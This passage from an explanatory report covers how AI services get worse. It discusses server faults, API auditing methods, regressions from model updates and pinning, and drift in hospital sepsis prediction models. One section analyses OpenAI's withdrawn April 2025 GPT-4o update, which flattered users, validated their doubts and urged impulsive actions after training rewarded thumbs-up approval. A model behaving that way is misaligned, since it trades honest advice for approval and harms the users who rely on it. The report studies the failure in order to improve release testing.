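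A later incident offers limited evidence about whether better server tests work. In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to the product software around the model, and says staff could immediately confirm that the API and the model servers were unaffected. Better server tests should make such quick confirmation possible, although the company doesn't say how it knew. Its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. One of the problems was a bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A test that starts a new session each time would never trigger this bug.

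### Making the outputs identical

If healthy servers always gave identical answers to the same prompt, an operator could treat any difference as a fault, and a single prompt might be enough to reveal one. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this on fixed hardware by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version.

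LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version of the technique for SGLang, a popular program for serving models. Over 50 trials of a test, SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but only one in the new mode. Jobs in the new mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster of the three software options. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators rarely use the technique for live services.

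The slowdown can be much greater with large models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixing the order of addition cut the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. The CoRun system keeps the standard fast software and pads every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer. It produced between 15% and 324% more output than the fixed-order method. In one measurement, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed-order method and 32.6 with CoRun, so CoRun was still 68% slower than normal.

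CoRun guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, which isn't enough for a company that runs one model on three kinds of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that uses only arithmetic operations that follow a common rounding standard, so that different generations of GPU give exactly the same result.

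If every server had the compiler fault, they might all give the same wrong answer. But that consistency would have made the fault much easier to diagnose, because engineers struggled with a prompt that failed on one request and worked on the next.

### Checking an API from outside

Customers can't see which servers or weights are behind an API. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses statistics to test whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), that audit found that a third of the Llama services it tested deviated from the published weights. Differences in hardware and software also change the answers, so this doesn't prove that the providers were cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences even between copies of the same model at a reputable provider.

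That study also found that the test loses power when a provider swaps the model for only some requests, and that it did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a substitute. The Claude routing bug affected 16% of requests at its worst, so an outside audit of this kind would probably have missed it.

A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some APIs return with their answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average these over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. To judge whether a difference is real, they repeatedly shuffle the results between the periods and count how often this produces a difference as large.

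They compared the method with two alternatives on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The score below is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than it does a second sample from the original, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs assume one sample an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
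| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test on longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, so the main advantage over the algebra questions is the lower price. Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, return these probabilities.

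Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, but had no way to check the results. Of the four providers they asked, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip, or a harmful change from a harmless one, so they propose it as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller test.

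Other audits need only the model's text output. *One Token Is Enough* identifies which model is replying from the bias in its one-token answers, such as the "random" number it picks most often. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims to catch providers that substitute another model only part of the time, by comparing each answer with many from a trusted copy of the expected model. Running a trusted copy requires the weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. A Claude customer can instead save graded answers to its own test questions and repeat the test later, which would show a large drop in quality but not its cause.

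## Testing a model update: the GPT-4o release withdrawn in April 2025

A service can get worse because its developer has replaced the model with a new version, as well as through server faults like those behind Claude's faulty answers in 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

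### How approval can rise while answers get worse

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things.

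The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in the weights could be enough to do this. Suppose a user asks about her plan to put all her savings into a café. On the main signal, a frank answer scores 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6. On the thumbs-up signal, the frank answer scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs-up signal, the total scores are

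frank: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.7 − 0.1w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above 0.25, so raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 would switch the training from rewarding frankness to rewarding flattery. The model's answers would then get more approval but contain worse advice.

People seem to reward flattery that is bad for them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which participants consulted an AI about a personal conflict. Those who got sycophantic answers were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, but more likely to say they would use the model again.

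### The tests it passed

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version. But flattery raises thumbs-up ratings, so an A/B test that counts those ratings is a poor check on a model trained to get them.

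OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published principles for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. It says managers released the model anyway because users in the A/B test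 had come back more often.

The accounts agree that testers had doubts about the update, but managers released it because the quantitative test results looked good. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

### Five days in April

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable, whereas Cloudflare's engineers needed six minutes to restore an old data file.

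Rollback also depends on having a good version to return to. The Decoder reports that the restored version, from March, had its own problems with sycophancy, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already receiving worrying emails about users' conversations that month. OpenAI describes the older version as "more balanced", but neither of its accounts includes a measurement of either version's sycophancy.

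### What each release test can catch

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a team runs on every new version to see whether anything has got worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a suite owned by the customer, who sorts the tests by risk and sets a limit for each group. An update that breaks a limit goes to staff for review instead of being deployed. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database tasks must pass, every JSON output (structured text that other programs read) must be valid, and no code may violate the security rules.

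Separate limits matter because an average can hide a serious fault. If JSON tasks make up a tenth of the suite and their pass rate falls from 100% to 80%, the overall score drops by only two points, which a small improvement in the other tasks would cancel out.

Chishti and colleagues tested the approach by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login functions performed well, while JSON tasks often broke when they switched models. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But other prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so the failure could easily have been due to chance.

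They ran each prompt three to five times, which reveals frequent failures but often misses occasional ones. If a new version gets a task wrong 10% of the time, five runs will all pass 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Strict limits, however, can block a sound model. If a suite has 200 tests and the model passes each one 99% of the time, requiring it to pass every test will block it in 87% of attempts.

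When nobody has a list of correct answers, a tester can ask the same question in several ways and check that the answers agree. To look for sycophancy, the tester could present a business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then compare the verdicts. OpenAI could have run such a test in April without deciding how good any of the plans were, although the test would not detect a model that praises every plan regardless of who wrote it.

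A live comparison can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but only if the fault makes users behave differently and the operator interprets the change correctly. Extra visits from users who enjoy being flattered look the same as extra visits from users who got good advice. A short trial also can't show the effects of months of use, and OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

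A release limit applies only to what somebody measures, so all these controls can miss a decline in anything else. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the requirements that developers tend to leave out of prompts. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that included some and omitted others. Then they compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. In 22.9% of cases, a newer version met a requirement less often. Among requirements missing from the prompt, 5.9% got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for requirements in the prompt. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim.

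A requirement that nobody wrote down probably has no test, so tests are least likely to catch the behaviour that is most likely to get much worse. Putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19% as they added requirements, because models struggle to follow many instructions at once. A developer can still test for a requirement without stating it in the prompt.

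After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that testers' concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release, even when the A/B results are good. The second change is more valuable because it could also stop the release of a model with a fault that no test covers.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A year later, updates to the software around Claude caused the complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic identified three changes.

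| Change | In effect (2026) | What users noticed | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to cut long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Slightly lower quality and much faster replies |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | No fault |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No fault |

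The first change was a misjudgement, not a failure of testing. Anthropic knew it reduced quality but thought users would accept that in return for speed. Users complained, but most kept the new default even after the company added notices telling them how to change it, so they would have seemed content from usage figures alone.

The second, the idle-session bug, got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on the newer Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that finds a known bug may also flag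 a lot of sound code.

The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. It passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately reversed the change. A broader set of evaluations could have caught the drop before release.

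Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might reduce quality, it has also promised a gradual release and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before wider release. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers. InfoQ (2026) attributes the missed faults partly to staff using different versions, but this can't fully explain the reasoning bug, because Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version.

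InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything she found, but her approach is useful because an operator can count how often a model reads files before editing them, even if the operator doesn't know whether the resulting code is correct.

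### How often updates break what worked

An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still introduce errors on many questions that the older version answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of older and newer models on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Yet the newer model failed on between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions the older one had answered correctly, and on at least 20% in half of the comparisons.

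Some of these losses are due to chance. On one multiple-choice test, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a correct guess can easily become a wrong one after an update. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The lowest rates came from a test of school-level maths on which most of the models did well, which suggests that updates break fewer answers on tasks that a model already does well.

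An operator could try to combine the strengths of both versions by sending risky questions to the older one. Sheng and Lu tested this in three cases, sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest to the older model. Only one case showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming problems, which is about three more problems solved. In the other two, the older model introduced as many errors as it fixed, or slightly more.

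More recent commercial models show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with grades given by people. It kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. With a simple prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost 2.3% of correct judgements, and moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0%.

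The 28.0% and the corresponding figure for the Gemini update must be shares of all judgements, although the paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements. The share of grades that exactly matched the human ones fell from 56% to 36% on one test set and from 60% to 39% on the other. Losing 28% of the correct grades would lower these figures by at most 17 points, but they fell by 20 and 21 points. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini got right. For the Gemini update, the loss was about 5%.

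Part of the Gemini figure may be noise, since individual answers can change even when the model doesn't. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests three times and found that the averages barely moved, but individual grades may still have changed. The GPT result is far too large for noise to explain, but it depends on the prompt. When a more detailed prompt had the model check each passage against a list of questions, GPT-5 Mini matched the human grades more often than GPT-4o Mini did.

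Rolling back can also break answers. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of judgements, while moving back would lose 21.8%. A customer who has spent months building on the newer version may therefore find a rollback more disruptive than the original update.

### Whether pinning a version protects customers

Pinning means asking a provider for a specific version of a model, such as the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, instead of whichever is current. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning and rerunning the full set of evaluations after even a minor update. Pinning gives a customer time to rerun them, because a new release doesn't reach the customer's product until the customer switches.

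Pinning a model doesn't guarantee that the service stays the same. The Claude routing bug affected people who hadn't changed models, and pinning wouldn't have protected Claude Code's users from changes to the software around the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had three incidents on the social network X in 2025 after someone altered its system prompt.

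Customers also cannot easily check that they are getting the version they pinned. Chauvin and colleagues suspected changes even in models with published weights, where the name should refer to one fixed set of weights. For each service they monitored, they suspected an average of 2.2 changes a year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method, run on 131 services, that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and works without the output probabilities that many providers withhold.

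Pinning also only postpones an update, because providers eventually retire old versions. Yu and colleagues found that moving between generations of a model tended to break more judgements than a minor update did. A customer who stays on one version until it is retired may have to make the larger move with little time to test it.

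## Drift after deployment: hospital sepsis prediction

A model can get worse even if nobody updates it, because the data it receives change. In a hospital, new kinds of patient, new treatments and new ways of keeping records can all cause this drift. Much of the evidence comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, released in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

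### A weak start, then COVID-19

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

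The usual measure of such a model's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan team measured 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

Drift doesn't explain this gap. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. TechTarget reports that a review of studies published up to August 2025 also found weak performance, with an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model. A hospital that had used Epic's figure as its baseline could have mistaken a model that was weak from the start for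 one that had drifted.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from additional patients whose readings triggered alerts. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so some or even most of the extra alerts may have been correct. But nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

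### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Two other studies tested the second version without showing clinicians its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,951 visits at Tufts Medicine.

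| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| The same visits | 2, adjusted at each site | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not adjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

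The second version did better than the first at all four sites in the 2026 comparison, but roughly three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

The 60% also excludes the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The model gives no reliable score without one. With these patients included, it caught about 42% of all cases, though clinicians may not need a prediction for someone who arrives already septic.

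These figures measure the model's performance once per patient, but staff receive alerts throughout a stay. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. With this hourly measure, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The 2026 comparison of the two versions found a smaller fall, to between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window.

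Muting repeat alerts reduces their number but can make them less useful. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm silences a later correct one. Hospitals that follow Wong and colleagues' recommendation to mute alerts to reduce the burden on staff should test the muting rule along with the model.

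Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions between two annual reviews could therefore record a change of as much as 0.09 without any drift. With the definitions held constant, the team's weekly checks found no drift, but they covered less than six months, which is too short to rule out a slow decline.

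### Three kinds of drift

A model estimates an outcome y, such as sepsis, from inputs x, such as temperature and blood pressure. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution of x and y in training and in later use. Three kinds of change can cause one:

- The inputs change, so P(x) is different. A hospital might start admitting older patients.
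- The outcome becomes more or less common, so P(y) is different. Sepsis might rise from 3% to 6% of stays.
- The relation between them changes, so P(y | x) is different. A new virus might cause readings that used to indicate bacterial sepsis.

They can also occur together, as they may well have done in 2020, and alert counts alone can't separate them.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a change in the outcome can matter on its own. It examines another algorithm, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to estimate which of its more than five million primary-care patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. The researchers applied the same formula to records from 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.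 This fall did not show up in overall accuracy, as the published shares of correct classifications add up to 89.87% for both 2016 and 2020.

Kolla and colleagues attribute the decline to a rarer outcome and to shifts in the inputs, such as more telehealth and fewer office visits. The outcome seems to account for nearly all of it. Because the VA always flags the top 10%, the share of flagged veterans who have the outcome equals

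share of outcomes caught × prevalence / 0.10.

The algorithm caught about 48% of outcomes in both years, while prevalence fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The formula gives about 18% for 2016 and 14% for 2020, so the algorithm ranked veterans about as well as before, but fewer of them had the outcome. Some alarms counted as false may have been for veterans who needed hospital care but stayed away during the pandemic.

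### The population stability index

Operators often monitor inputs because they don't have to wait for outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each group at launch (e) with the current share (a):

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e).

By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as too small to need action. Suppose a hospital's patients fall into three groups, and the model's accuracy differs from group to group.

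| Group | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 95% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 90% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 60% |

The population stability index (PSI) is 0.063, too low to trigger a warning. Yet overall accuracy falls from 86.5% to 83.0%, so the model makes about a quarter more mistakes.

The PSI measures how much the patient mix has changed, not whether the change does harm. If group C had instead shrunk to 10% and group A had grown to 60%, the PSI would have been higher, at 0.088, but accuracy would have risen to 90.0%. If the mix had stayed the same while accuracy in group A dropped to 85%, the PSI would have been zero and overall accuracy would have been 81.5%.

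The PSI can also be calculated for a model's outputs. Splitting the patients in the 24 hospitals into those with and without an alert gives a PSI of 0.03 two weeks after the first COVID-19 cases and 0.10 after three weeks. The share of patients with an alert had more than doubled before the PSI reached its customary warning level. Subdividing the two groups into narrower score bands could raise the PSI but never lower it, so a finer split might have given the warning sooner.

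A hospital that knows the model's accuracy in each group can estimate the loss better by multiplying each group's change in share by the model's accuracy in that group and adding the results. In the example, this gives −9.5 + 0 + 6 = −3.5 points, which is exactly the loss. The calculation assumes that accuracy within each group hasn't changed, which the hospital can confirm only by checking outcomes.

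### Drift detectors on chest X-rays

More elaborate detectors compare whole images or a model's internal calculations. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested three such detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. One compared compressed versions of the images, another compared the outputs of a model that looks for 14 conditions, and the third combined the two. Each checked whether a recent sample differed from an earlier one by more than chance would explain.

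The combined detector flagged the first COVID-19 wave after a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. The researchers conclude that monitoring performance alone isn't enough, but an operator concerned only with wrong answers could just as reasonably call the detection a false alarm. The average can still hide a problem. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages did.

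How quickly a detector picks up a change depends on the size of the change and on who the new patients are. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was large enough to detect, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. The combined detector picked up a 40% increase in male patients with samples of 4,000 images, but never with samples of 500. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

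In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an alarm means harm. They applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur and lower contrast, to public X-rays read by two existing models. A detector that monitored the models' internal representation of each image raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one that monitored the outputs did so in 52%. When the researchers altered the internal representation in six ways that left every output the same, the first detector raised an alarm every time and the second never did.

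The average shift in the predicted probabilities best indicated how much worse those probabilities became, but a signal from the internal representation best predicted a loss of AUROC, so no single detector was best for every kind of harm. The evidence is limited because the image changes were artificial and both models fell short of the researchers' own quality standard on these X-rays. Still, outputs are easy to record, and an alarm based on them at least shows that what clinicians see has changed.

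### Late and distorted outcomes

With outcome data, a hospital can also measure detection and false-alarm rates directly and check calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Kolla and colleagues found that the VA algorithm's AUROC stayed stable while its calibration worsened among the veterans with the highest predicted risk, for whom the prediction matters most. To check the sepsis model's calibration, a hospital would first need to convert its scores to probabilities, because a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

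Outcomes can arrive late, so a hospital cannot fully check a 90-day prediction made in December until March. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the delay but can miss a change that affects only later deaths.

A more awkward problem is that successful treatment makes the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and that without the alerts 30 of these and 20 of the others would develop sepsis. The model catches 60% of cases, and 30% of its alerts are correct. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents half of the 30 cases, the records will show only 15 cases among the patients with alerts. The model will then appear to catch 43% of cases, with 15% of its alerts correct. More effective treatment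 would lower both figures further, so a hospital could abandon a model because its alerts were helping to prevent sepsis.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true share of real alerts = observed share − (change in overall outcome rate caused by the model) / (share of patients with an alert).

In the example, the model lowers the overall rate by 1.5 points and 10% of patients have an alert, so the correction adds 15 points (1.5 / 0.10) to the uncorrected 15%, giving 30%. The correction worked well in simulations, but a hospital can't count the cases it prevented, so it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

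Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition, which the 2026 comparison used, counts an infection only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found that sepsis rates didn't change when the new version replaced the old one. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version had been prompting clinicians too.

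A hospital could avoid both distortions by withholding randomly chosen patients' scores from clinicians. Ansari and colleagues warn that this may put patients at risk once staff rely on the model. It's also slow, because estimating a detection rate of 60% to within 10 points takes about 92 sepsis cases. If 3% of patients develop sepsis and the hospital withholds 5% of scores, collecting those cases takes about 61,000 visits. A silent trial like those at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoids the ethical problem, but only before clinicians start using the model.

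### Recalibrating, retraining or switching off

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without changing how it ranks patients. If only the prevalence has changed, the operator can multiply each patient's predicted odds by the new odds of the outcome and divide by the old odds. With the VA's fall in prevalence, a predicted risk of 20% would become about 16%. This corrects the stated risk, but the same veterans stay in the top 10%, so the share of flagged veterans who have the outcome stays at about 14%. To raise that share, the VA would have to flag fewer people and miss more of those who need help.

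Kolla and colleagues advise recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. They retrained the VA algorithm on the 2016 records without the inputs most associated with drift. For comparison, they also retrained it on records from 2018 and 2019 with every input. Removing the inputs didn't reduce the drift, which is unsurprising if the drift occurred mainly because the outcome became rarer. They don't report results for retraining on the newer records in the main text of their article, so the main text offers little evidence for or against their advice.

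The revised sepsis model beat the original on the same patients, which is the best evidence here that replacing a model can help. But Epic changed the type of model and added local adjustment at the same time, and all four health systems used the adjustment, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The unadjusted version had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, within the range for the adjusted versions. This suggests that the new design accounts for much of the gain, although the patients were different.

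Retraining a model on data from a hospital that already uses it can make the new model underestimate risk. If alerts lead to prompt treatment for patients with a certain warning sign, many of them will recover, and the new model may learn that the sign is harmless. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating therefore needs current data from patients whose care the model hasn't influenced. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the alternative of predicting each patient's outcome under a stated treatment. This needs data from randomised trials or careful adjustment for why some patients got the treatment and others didn't.

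A hospital can switch a model off quickly, as Michigan did in April 2020, but what it loses depends on how much the model was contributing. In the university's pre-pandemic data, only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays, or about one in 38, involved sepsis that clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time. Pausing the alerts therefore probably lost few useful warnings, though the study of the 24 hospitals didn't examine how patients fared. Michigan later resumed using the original version, then installed the new one in 2024. More than 100 other healthcare organisations still used the original in August 2025, about three years after Epic released the better version.

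### The US regulator's position

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stresses the importance of monitoring medical AI after release but doesn't specify how to detect drift, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. The agency is more specific about updates. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), allows manufacturers to seek approval for changes in advance by submitting a plan that describes the changes they expect to make and how they will assess them.

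Once FDA has authorised a device with such a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Some other changes still need a new application. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, and it covers only software that FDA regulates as a medical device.

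Retraining suits such a plan because a manufacturer can set the pass mark before it sees the new model. *AEGIS* describes a system that uses a preset pass mark, and reports a trial on public sepsis data. The system rejects any retrained model that catches fewer than 65% of cases in a fixed test set, and refers borderline models to clinicians. The fixed test set makes versions easy to compare but goes out of date as the hospital's patients change, so the system measures drift separately. *AEGIS* presents the trial as a demonstration of the approval process, not as evidence that the model is fit for clinical use.

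Kolla and colleagues want regulators to go further, with regular audits for recertification and standards for acceptable drift. The choice of measure would matter as much as the limit. An audit that measured only the VA algorithm's accuracy would have found no change between 2016 and 2020, even though the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell by more than a fifth.

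## Tampered packages, model files and weights

The people who run an AI service write only a small part of its software. They download most of the rest, and often the model, from public sites. An attacker who replaces one of these downloads can steal data or change the service's answers, even if the training data were clean and the model performed well in every test.

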